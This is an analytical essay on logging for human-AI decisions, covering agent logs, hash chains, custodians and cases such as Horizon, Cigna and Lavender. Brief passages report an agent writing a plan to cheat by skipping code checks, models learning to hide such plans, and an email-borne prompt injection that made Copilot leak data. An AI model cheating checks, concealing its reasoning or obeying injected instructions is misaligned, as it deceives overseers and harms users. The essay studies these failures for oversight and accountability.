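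Recorded reasons still have some value despite both findings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to keep a model's written reasoning for investigators. They mention a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also point out that penalising models for writing down such plans can teach them to hide the plans. A written plan to cheat is therefore stronger evidence of misconduct than its absence is of good behaviour.

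An investigator should check a reason against the other evidence, as she would a witness statement. "Closing on base" is a claim about the track, which the radar data can confirm or refute. "Hostile profile" is vaguer and may only repeat what was on the screen. The operator's reason also omits the warning, perhaps because she judged it unimportant or had forgotten it. Investigators can also test a model's reason by replaying the decision without the cited factor. If the recommendation stays the same, that factor was probably not decisive.

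Writing a reason in free text takes time, and tired people soon learn to paste the same sentence. Choosing from a menu is quicker but records less information. It seems sensible to ask for a reason only when the operator departs from the recommendation, dismisses a serious warning or knows something that the system does not, and to let her attach the evidence. Her own words matter most in the last case because no other field would contain what she knows, for example that a pilot has just radioed that he can see weapons on the drone.

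### What language models and agents add

A conventional classifier generally gives the same score for the same input, version and settings, so a short entry recording these is enough to reproduce the score. A language model's output depends on its whole prompt, most of which the operator may never see. The log therefore needs to include all of it: the operator's question, the earlier conversation and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

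Changes to those instructions can cause failures on their own. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A model's name also doesn't reliably identify its version. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, but users saw the same name before and after the update. When a company builds its product on another company's model, its log has to cover that model as well. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that designers ask whether the log includes each request to an outside component, along with the component's response and version.

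Many systems also retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. The log should include the retrieved text, since a web page can change and an internal file may move. The retrieved text may also contain an attack. Researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak sensitive data by putting instructions in an email that it would read. An investigator who had only the question and the answer would not be able to tell what caused the leak.

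An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a bank account. Its activity log should include every tool request and response, especially failures. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders. Sometimes the lookup fails because the agent has reached a limit on requests, and it gives generic advice instead. Without a record of the failed request, the advice would look like poor judgement.

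The log proposed in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also covers what the agent was allowed to do. It begins with the agent's objectives, constraints, permissions and configuration, then records human approvals, overrides and corrections. The paper illustrates the log with an agent that writes emails to customers, but does not test it in practice. In this example, the rules require a person's approval once the email exists. A language model decides whether it does, and the log includes the model's verdict and reason. If the model wrongly decided that the email did not exist, nobody would be asked for approval, and a log of only human decisions would have no entry. An agent's log should therefore record every decision about whether to involve a person.

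Language models also vary from run to run because they choose each word partly at random, and turning the randomness down does not always prevent this. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) reports that one prompt, run 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero, produced 80 different answers, and traces the variation to the way servers process requests in batches. The log must therefore contain the answer itself, since a rerun may not reproduce it. Investigators can still learn from a replay, but they should run it many times. If the model recommends an attack in 990 of 1,000 runs, the recommendation was typical of the system. If it does so in 30, the crew was unlucky to receive it, but the designers had still built a system that would eventually give some crew that recommendation.

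All this makes agent logs long, and prompts tend to contain personal data, passwords and other secrets. The AI Act offers little guidance on what to leave out. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems never contain the words "agent" or "reasoning", and the Act treats a chain of several services and a model as a single system. A provider could read this as permission to log only what enters and leaves the chain, which would make an error in the middle very hard to find.

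### Three templates

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which continuously stores data on its sensor readings and internal state. They argued that investigators would need this data to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. Their later draft standard for social robots, written with colleagues, also covers the robot's control decisions. In the air-defence case, such a recorder would hold the radar data and the classification. But the recorder is meant for a machine that acts by itself, and it covers people mainly as part of the robot's surroundings, so the designer would have to add the operator's screen, the warning and the standing order.

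UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver steering. It requires them to have a recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. The recorder makes an entry when the driving system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it by steering or braking, and when certain emergencies, failures and collisions occur. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a cause. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version.

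The list is short and the same for every manufacturer, and it shows who was in control, which people argue about after almost every crash. It doesn't show why the driver or the system acted as it did, because the recorder need not store what the cameras saw or what the dashboard displayed. The same list for the drone would include the alert and the approval, but not the 0.87 or the age of the identity data. Timestamps are also allowed to be off by a second, which would be too imprecise for a case like Uber's, where the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

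The third template, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 with its European counterpart prEN 18229-1, covers all kinds of AI systems, so it is less specific. CEN's draft *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) suggests that an entry can contain a time, a source, a type of event, the data and a severity level. It gives a user's override as an example of an event and a screenshot as an example of an entry. The provider chooses which events to log, but must base the choice on risk and justify the criteria in the technical documentation. This justification is probably the template's most useful feature for an inquiry, because investigators can ask to see why the provider decided not to log dismissed warnings, for example.

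The required contents seem weighted toward machine faults. VDE's *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025) summarises the draft, listing error codes, retries, fallback mechanisms and recovery steps, along with times, components and, where privacy permits, user IDs. In the sample case no component failed, so there would be no error code to log. The European draft has a similar slant, explaining traceability under Article 12 as being able to verify that the system operated as the version on the market and within its intended purpose. The air-defence system could pass that test and still have misled its crew. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more generally that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still fail to support human oversight.

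CEN's draft goes further than the Act's six-month retention requirement. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires providers to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

Neither standard appears to be in force yet. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international text had become a final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published on Portail Qualité by Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed both as under development. DIN's undated project page, *Artificial intelligence*, already gives the international standard's title as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but describes the German version as a final draft. Publication in Europe is forecast for 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the international text,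 a few months before the first logging duties apply.

The accelerated schedule may affect what the European standard covers. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive response at the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next edition. If someone commented this year that the draft neglects the operator's screen, the first edition might well be published without fixing that.

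A designer will have to combine these templates. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed existing formats for logging decisions and found none that captured context, logic, links between systems, decision quality, human overrides and times together. For a human-AI team, the UN recorder's fixed list of handovers is a good core because a manufacturer cannot trim it. The designer can add the screen, inputs and settings from the sample record, and the international draft's requirement to justify whatever the log leaves out.

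### Recording everything or selected events

The case for recording everything is that nobody knows beforehand what will matter. According to the introduction to the international draft, developers cannot fully know what to log until the system is running, and the relevance of events changes over time. Choosing what to record also gives power to whoever chooses, often the manufacturer. Driouich and colleagues' tool flags any log that relies only on samples or manual entries.

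A continuous video of one screen at four megabits per second takes up about 43 gigabytes a day, nearly a hundred times as much as the 500 still images. The other problems with heavy logging are more serious than storage. It can slow the system down, which matters when an operator has thirty seconds to decide, and an investigator may struggle to find the relevant minute. A complete recording of someone's working day is also surveillance, whatever its purpose, and a breach would expose every patient or target who appeared on the screen.

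CEN allows the level of detail to vary, for example by logging more often during a cyberattack. A sensible design has two layers. The first records a fixed set of fields, like those in the sample record, for every decision, including those that nobody took. The second records screens, sensor data and prompts in detail, and the system overwrites this recording after a set period unless something triggers a save.

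Besides errors, the triggers for saving a record should include dismissed warnings, scores close to the threshold and recent changes of settings. Any one of these would have made the system save a record about the survey drone. Errors alone would not have, because the software worked as designed and the operator agreed with it. A complaint from outside should also be a trigger, since the owner of a missing drone may know that something has gone wrong before the crew does.

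How long to wait before overwriting recordings depends on the field, as the retention period does. A week might be enough for air defence, where people usually learn quickly what they have hit, except when the strike is in territory nobody can visit. In radiology a week would be too short, so the hospital should save the scan and the screen image for every case from the start. It can probably do without the video.

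## Keeping the record complete, unaltered and retrievable

The air-defence crew's log could hold every field in the sample record and still be nearly useless to an inquiry. The recorder may have been off during the minute that matters. Someone may have removed the warning about the old drone register. If the clock gains one second a day and nobody corrects it, after a month it will be half a minute out, more than three times as long as the operator took to decide. The vendor may have deleted Classifier 5.2, so that nobody can rerun the radar track through it. The only complete copy may also belong to the organisation with the most to lose from it, and outsiders then cannot tell whether a gap is accidental or deliberate.

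Cryptography deals with later edits cheaply and well. The other problems call for a second record, a different custodian or careful archiving.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used one, the fingerprint is 32 bytes long however large the data is. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, a changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share one. In a hash chain, each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it, and its own fingerprint covers both:

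h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Here are three entries from the drone case, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10: system recommends attack, confidence 0.87 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:12: warning, "Identity data 14 months old" | 7c1e | b40a |
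| 3 | 14:02:19: Operator B approves | b40a | 2f95 |

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to "Identity data current". An auditor recomputes the fingerprints from the top. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but entry 2 now gives e613 where the log holds b40a, so the first mismatch is at entry 2. If the forger replaces b40a with e613 there, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 still stores b40a as entry 2's fingerprint, and the mismatch moves to entry 3. The forger then has to replace b40a in entry 3 too and recompute entry 3's own fingerprint, which changes from 2f95 to 91d8.

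*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, adds a running number to each row of the log. Its checking tool finds the first break and reports whether a number is missing, a row has the wrong predecessor, or a row was altered. This helps investigators tell a deletion from an edit.

Whoever runs the log can still defeat the chain by recomputing every fingerprint after the edit, which takes a computer seconds. The new chain is internally consistent, but its last fingerprint is 91d8 instead of 2f95, and only someone who kept a copy of 2f95 can notice the change. The organisation therefore has to store the latest fingerprint regularly with an outsider or somewhere nobody can overwrite it.

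How often the team should lodge a fingerprint depends on how much history it can tolerate losing. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by a language model, points out that an attacker could also delete the whole log or substitute a new one. The interval between lodgings determines how much could disappear without immediate detection. The paper suggests lodging after every privileged action where the risk is high, and once per mission for a low-risk simulator. If the air-defence crew lodged a fingerprint only at midnight, a forger would have almost ten hours to rewrite the record of what happened at 14:02. Lodging one after every approval would add little data, since each fingerprint is only 32 bytes.

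### Batches, timestamps and erasure

A busy hospital may prefer to lodge one fingerprint for a whole batch of entries. It can do this with a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove later that an entry was in the batch, the hospital produces the entry and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, from which anyone can recompute the root. It doesn't have to show a court other patients' records. The proof stays short because each level halves the number of fingerprints, so 80 million entries need only 27 levels. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof for a log of that size took 3 kilobytes.

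The outsider can be a timestamping service, which signs the root together with the time. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' actions against signed mandates, plans to use services with "qualified" status under EU law, whose timestamps carry a legal presumption of integrity. Such a timestamp proves that the entries existed by a certain moment, but not that they were true. If the approval console's clock was eight seconds slow, the service will have signed entries that contain the wrong time.

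*aiAuthZ* describes a way to erase personal data, as privacy law may require once the retention period ends, while keeping a chain that exposes every deletion. Each row's fingerprint covers a digest of the content, and the content itself sits in a separate encrypted field. The system can clear that field, leave the row in place and add an entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify that a decision took place and how it turned out. But a patient can no longer learn from the record what the software displayed next to her scan, so the choice of retention period matters as much as before.

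### Events that never reached the log

The chain stays intact even if the software never wrote the warning to the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, calls completeness "an explicit non-goal" and guarantees only the integrity of the events it receives. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. That claim can hold for entries that reached the log, but it can hold for all events only if the agent can act only through the component that writes the entries.

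*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that checking a log cannot reveal a forbidden action that nobody logged, because the entries, signatures and lodged fingerprints are the same as if the agent had never taken it. The paper also cites an experiment that inserted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but its result fits the argument.

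A log is better evidence that something happened than that it didn't. One authentic entry can establish that an operator dismissed a warning. To establish that no warning appeared, an inquiry needs an independent record that would have contained it, such as the display's history of what it showed. This second record can be crude. If a weapon's counter shows five shots and the log holds four approvals, either an entry is missing or someone fired without approval.

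Designers can also make gaps visible in the log itself. If a recorder writes a short entry every minute, even when nothing is happening, missing entries show that it stopped. Without these regular entries, a period when the recorder was off looks the same as one when nothing happened.

### Who should hold the log

| Custodian | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's organisation | Knows the people and circumstances; can respond to a complaint at once | May lose or alter what embarrasses it |
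| Vendor | Has the model versions and the skill to interpret the data | Is a likely defendant; may close, or retire the model |
| Independent body | Has little stake in the result | Costs money, is one more target for a breach, and receives only what others send |

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows the risk of leaving the data with the vendor. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay more than $240 million.

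The lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family accused Tesla of hiding or losing key evidence, including data and video from the seconds before the crash. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, Tesla repeatedly denied having this evidence until a forensic data expert hired by the plaintiffs found it. Tesla then said that it had made a mistake and hadn't thought the data was there.

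In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence at trial "more than supported" it. Tesla indicated that it would appeal, and claims that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) calculates that Tesla would owe a nine-figure sum even with the cap.

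The verdict doesn't establish that Tesla concealed anything, and the jury had much else to consider, including how the company had described Autopilot. But an honest mistake would have kept the data from the plaintiffs just as a lie would. After a crash, an expert can also examine the car's hardware. A hospital whose scan reader runs on the vendor's servers has no such hardware to examine, so it can hardly dispute a vendor's claim to have no log of a scan. A fingerprint of the log, deposited with a third party on the day of the scan, would at least prove that the log had existed.

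Neutral custodians can fail too. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions that people in the courts service of England and Wales covered up a software bug that had caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost. It therefore seems best to divide the record-keeping. The operator's organisation would keep the full log, including its own copy of whatever the vendor's servers record, and the vendor would keep the model versions. An independent body would receive the fingerprints as they are created and, after a serious error, a sealed copy of everything relevant before anyone has had time to alter it.

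### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

An unaltered record can still be false. Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office installed in branches across Britain, showed false shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts relied on its data to convict more than 900 subpostmasters, who run the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), there had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. An Act of Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions in May 2024. A hash chain would not have revealed that a figure was wrong when the software first recorded it, and might have made the figure look more trustworthy.

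English law made such figures hard to contest. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer evidence inadmissible unless the prosecution could show that the computer was working properly. The Post Office wanted this changed because prosecutions might fail on technical requirements, according to the Law Gazette. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) paraphrases this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

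The ministry doubts that the presumption was the real cause. In a statement reported by BCS, the professional body for computing, it blamed deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, which changing the presumption would not fix. The ministry has a point, since the postmasters could have rebutted the presumption if they had known about the faults. But the presumption makes non-disclosure more damaging, because it leaves the defendant to find evidence that the other side holds. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it.

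Reform has been slow. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and, where someone reasonably challenged computer evidence, required the court to be satisfied that it was reliable before admitting it. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to change the rules of court. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the postmasters, cited a minister's letter on practice abroad. According to the letter, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests of a system before anyone can rely on its output, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in all three countries continued to function.

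The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, is more worried about the effect of requiring proof that the computer worked in every case with computer evidence. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) refer to "potentially severe consequences". The concern is reasonable because so many trials involve phone messages and camera footage. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken, but these would promote compliance with existing hearsay law without changing the presumption. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the part on hearsay, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

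In its May 2026 *Report to the Standing Committee*, the US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for now on a proposed Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. The committee has revised the text and will study it further, along with deepfakes.

In England, a court may therefore presume the log correct while an operator tries to prove that it isn't. For this reason, the organisation should keep evidence of the log's faults next to it, such as bug reports, failed checks, clock corrections and complaints from other users. It should disclose this evidence even if a defendant doesn't know to ask for it.

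### What a replay requires

A replay works only if someone archived everything that shaped the output. For the drone classifier, this means the radar track as the model received it, the copy of the register, the model file, the threshold and the code that prepared the data. The replay must use these saved copies and have no access to live sources, such as today's register.

For a language model, the record should cover the scaffolding as well as the prompt and tool responses. The scaffolding is the code that assembles the prompt and passes text between the model and its tools. Ezell and colleagues show why it matters with the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages. If investigators gave the same model the complete messages, it might fix the bug at once, and they would wrongly conclude that the failure was a fluke.

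The replay must also use the original system prompt. In September 2024, Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt so that the model would never call supposed events after its training cutoff unverified or rumours. A replay of an earlier question about a recent troop movement could give a different answer with the newer prompt.

A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, so the customer never has its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model behaves. Once the vendor retires the model and stops accepting requests for it, the customer can no longer replay the logged prompts, however good the log is. The vendor may still be able to replay them if it has kept the weights and software that can load them, but it has an interest in the outcome. Running the prompts on the successor model can show whether the problem persists, but not how likely the retired model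 was to give the original advice.

The organisation can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the vendor to deposit each version with a third party or to give several months' notice before retiring it. During the notice period, the organisation can rerun each disputed decision many times. A notice period doesn't help with errors that nobody has discovered yet, so where errors take years to surface, a model whose weights the organisation can store itself has an advantage. The organisation should also attempt a replay on the day it archives a version, because a missing file is easy to replace then and may be impossible to find five years later.

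The Post Office's older accounting program, Capture, shows how hard it can be to reconstruct a record later. Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised Capture, the Post Office said it had no information on it. He and other campaigners had to rely on people who came forward to help them piece together how the program worked. In March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, but the person convicted had died.

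### What storage costs

A log of 10,000 decisions a day at 200 kilobytes each grows by 2 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes in ten years. At two US cents per gigabyte per month, a plausible price for cloud storage, keeping ten years of records would cost about $150 a month, or $450 for three copies in different places. The fingerprints add a third of a megabyte a day.

The 200 kilobytes leave room for the fields in the sample record and a heavily compressed screen image. With a sharper image of one megabyte, the log would grow by about 12 gigabytes a day, which is still affordable. Medical scans are much larger, but a hospital already stores them in its image archive, so the log can hold a link and the scan's fingerprint. The fingerprint shows whether anyone has changed the scan since, though it can't restore the original.

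Model versions can take up more space than the decision log. A language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes, as much as ten weeks of the log. Anyone who updates such a model every fortnight will use most of their storage for old versions.

Storing a record doesn't guarantee that anyone can find or open it later. Losing the key to an encrypted log has much the same effect as deleting the data. A villager who complains about a strike knows the place and the approximate time, but not the track number, so staff must be able to search the log by place and time. When a complaint requires records to be kept, automatic deletion has to stop on the vendor's servers as well as the organisation's own. The best test is to pick an old decision at random every few months and ask someone from outside the team to reconstruct it.

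### Units that are cut off or under attack

A military unit may be offline for days because of jamming, or because its own transmissions would reveal its position. Its consoles should therefore write every entry to local storage first and send it later, so that the operator never waits for the network. They should write each entry immediately, because a recorder that holds the last minute in memory will lose that minute if a missile cuts the power.

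While the unit is offline, someone with control of its equipment could rebuild the chain from the last lodged fingerprint. But a fingerprint is small enough to send with a routine radio message, even when the log is far too large. If even that is too risky, neighbouring units can exchange fingerprints whenever they meet, so that a forger would need accomplices in both. Copying the entries to a second vehicle also protects them if the first is destroyed.

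If the enemy captures a console, they could learn from its log what the system can detect and how the crew responds. To prevent this, the console can encrypt each entry with a public key while headquarters keeps the private key. The console can then still add entries, but neither the captors nor the crew can read them.

Space is seldom a problem for the basic entries. At 500 decisions a day, they take up 100 megabytes daily, so a one-terabyte drive would last for decades. Continuous video of the screen would fill the same drive in a little over three weeks. When space runs short, the system should overwrite the oldest video first, keep anything that a trigger has saved, and log what it overwrote. It should also reserve some space, since an attacker could try to flood it with false alerts until it had no room left to record the real one.

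Jamming can also block the satellite signals that keep clocks accurate. When the unit reconnects, the console should log how far its clock has drifted before correcting it, so that investigators can estimate the true times of earlier entries. Until then, the chain preserves the order of the entries. Headquarters then compares the uploaded log with the fingerprints that it and the neighbouring units hold, and the unit explains any gap the same day, while the crew can still remember why the recorder stopped. A prompt explanation will also be easier to believe than one first given after an accusation, as the disputed log of the 2019 US strike at Baghuz in Syria suggests.

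## What response times and override rates show about human review

Operator B approved the attack on the survey drone nine seconds after the recommendation appeared. Investigators will want to know whether she reviewed the recommendation or merely approved it. A log can sometimes prove that an operator did not review a recommendation, but almost never that she did.

### What a short response time rules out

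Response times can show that a reviewer didn't read a recommendation in full, but they can't show that she did. A 150-word recommendation takes 36 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed. Someone who approves it after nine seconds has had time to read about 37 words, or half the text if she reads twice as fast. If she approves it after 40 seconds, she may have read it all, or she may have been on the phone or looking at another screen.

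Whether a response time is too short depends on what the screen showed. Operator B's recommendation was only a few words long. The warning about old identity data had five words, which take just over a second to read, and she dismissed it after two seconds. She could have read everything in nine seconds, so the time alone proves nothing against her. The interaction trace shows that she did not look into the drone's identity, because she never opened the identity page. When the facts that would expose an error are on a separate page, a record of what the operator opened is better evidence than the response time.

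Operators accused of deciding too quickly to have reviewed a case properly have two good replies. One is that experts recognise patterns fast, so an experienced radiologist may spot a large tumour almost at once. This is plausible for anything she can see in the image, but an air-defence officer couldn't know from experience that a drone had been added to the register last month. The other reply is that the operator had already studied the case on another screen. Investigators can check this if the log covers all the screens the operator used and identifies cases by the same number on each.

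They should also compare the time she took with the time she had. The system estimated that the drone would reach the base 21 seconds after Operator B approved the attack. If a visual check takes ten seconds, she could have asked for one and still had time to act, but if it takes a minute, waiting longer to approve would not have made room for one.

### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

Thousands of quick approvals are harder to explain away than one. In 2023 the newsrooms ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PXDX system flagged tests that were not listed for the patient's diagnosis, and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. That is a fifth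 of a second each, so the 1.2-second average probably doesn't describe how long anyone looked at a particular claim.

Decision counts can raise doubts about human review even without response times. A company scorecard credited one medical director with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. If she had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Investigators can do this calculation with any log that records names and dates. Unlike a single response time, it accounts for time a reviewer may have spent working on other screens.

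Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended this as efficient. A doctor does add little by confirming that a claim fails a fixed rule, but many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds, and a signature implies that one did.

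Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. The second doctor reached the wrong answer despite presumably spending more than 1.2 seconds on the case.

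The success rate of appeals may not measure the quality of review any better than time does, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case. A later ProPublica report cites a congressional committee's figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, under which patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Those refusals did not come from PXDX, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. The other 95% may have agreed with the denial or decided that a few hundred dollars was not worth the trouble.

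Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, later sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Their complaint also gives the 1.2-second figure, but in wording close to ProPublica's, so it should not count as a second measurement. An independent figure would have to come from Cigna's own logs.

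### What it means if nobody ever overrides

A reviewer who never rejects a recommendation looks like a rubber stamp, but she may simply not have met an error yet. Suppose the system errs in a share e of cases and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors. The chance that she overrides any given recommendation is then e × c, and the chance that she overrides none in n cases is

(1 − ec)^n

| System's error rate (e) | Share of errors caught (c) | Cases (n) | Chance of no override |
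|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 10 | 60% |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 100 | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | 37% |

Ten cases without an override show almost nothing about whether a reviewer catches every error. A hundred are strong evidence that the reviewer misses some if the system errs 5% of the time, but not if it errs 1% of the time. Investigators need to get the error rate from another source, such as later outcomes, because they cannot work it out from the overrides.

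The formula also assumes that errors occur independently, that the reviewer is equally likely to catch each one, and that she is free to override the system whenever she does. In practice errors cluster. An old copy of the drone register might cause no errors for months and then five in one afternoon, when a survey company starts work nearby. And if the reviewer's commander has told her to treat the system's output as an order, she may not override any of the errors she catches.

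Finally, the formula assumes that the reviewer never overrides correct advice. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 5% of its recommendations at random will override as often as a perfect reviewer but catch only 5% of the errors. A plausible override rate therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the advice. A very high rate, like those for drug alerts in hospitals, may mean that the advice is poor.

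The 8% in the table is the chance that a reviewer who catches half the errors would have no overrides, not the chance that a reviewer with no overrides catches half the errors. Suppose nine in ten reviewers catch half the errors and one in ten catches none. Among those with no overrides in 100 cases, about 58% will be reviewers who catch no errors. That justifies looking more closely at a reviewer, but not disciplining her. A false accusation is more likely when a manager checks a whole department for reviewers with no overrides. If 20 reviewers each catch half the errors, there is an 81% chance that at least one of them will have no overrides in her first 100 cases.

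### Measuring review directly

Response times and override rates are indirect evidence. An organisation can learn more by asking the operator for her own judgment before showing her the advice. Suppose a hospital does this for 200 scans, and the software is wrong about ten. The radiologist's first answer is right for eight of the ten, but her final answer, given after she sees the advice, is right for only three. She could read most of these scans correctly but gave up five correct answers to agree with the software. If her first answer had been right for only three, the problem would be her ability to read those scans, and telling her to trust herself more would not help.

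This distinction matters for assigning blame, and nobody can draw it from a log that holds only the final decision. However, the method takes time, so it suits a random sample of cases better than all of them, and it is unsuitable when a drone is thirty seconds away. A tired radiologist may also type a careless first answer just to reach the advice, so the log should record how long she spent on that answer and what she looked at.

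The other method is to plant recommendations that the organisation knows to be wrong and count how many the operator catches. At a 5% error rate, 400 ordinary cases contain about 20 errors, and identifying them may take years. With 20 planted errors, the organisation can estimate the operator's catch rate within weeks. An operator who catches none of them very probably catches less than 14% of errors of that kind, because someone who caught 14% would have only a 5% chance of missing all 20.

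A test with planted errors shows only whether operators catch errors of that kind. If the planted errors are cruder than the real ones, such as a scan labelled with the wrong body part, operators can do well on the test and still miss tumours. The test also needs enough correct recommendations to show whether operators reject good advice, which can make results worse. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and warn that human overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own.

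Planted errors must not hurt anyone. In air defence, they should be planted in exercises, or in software that blocks the attack after the operator approves it. In a hospital, the system must withdraw the false finding before it reaches the patient's file. The log should mark each planted case in a field that operators cannot see, or an inquiry may later mistake it for a real error.

Both methods measure how an operator usually works, not what she did in the disputed case. An operator who catches 18 of 20 planted errors can still let through a fatal one. Her score makes it less likely that she was careless, and investigators should weigh it alongside the response times and the interaction trace. Whether either method also reduces operators' automation bias is a separate question.

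### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known dispute over quick approvals concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that officers were not required to check why. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing.

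The figure comes from a senior officer's recollection, not from a log. In the longer text archived as AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), he says he handled dozens of targets a day and checked only that each was a man, usually by voice, because Hamas's military wing has no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still depended on a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

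If his account is accurate, the content of the check is more damning than its length. Twenty seconds is enough to hear whether a voice is male, but he says most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The check could not catch these mistakes, so c was zero for the most common type of error and would have stayed at zero if he had spent ten minutes on the same check.

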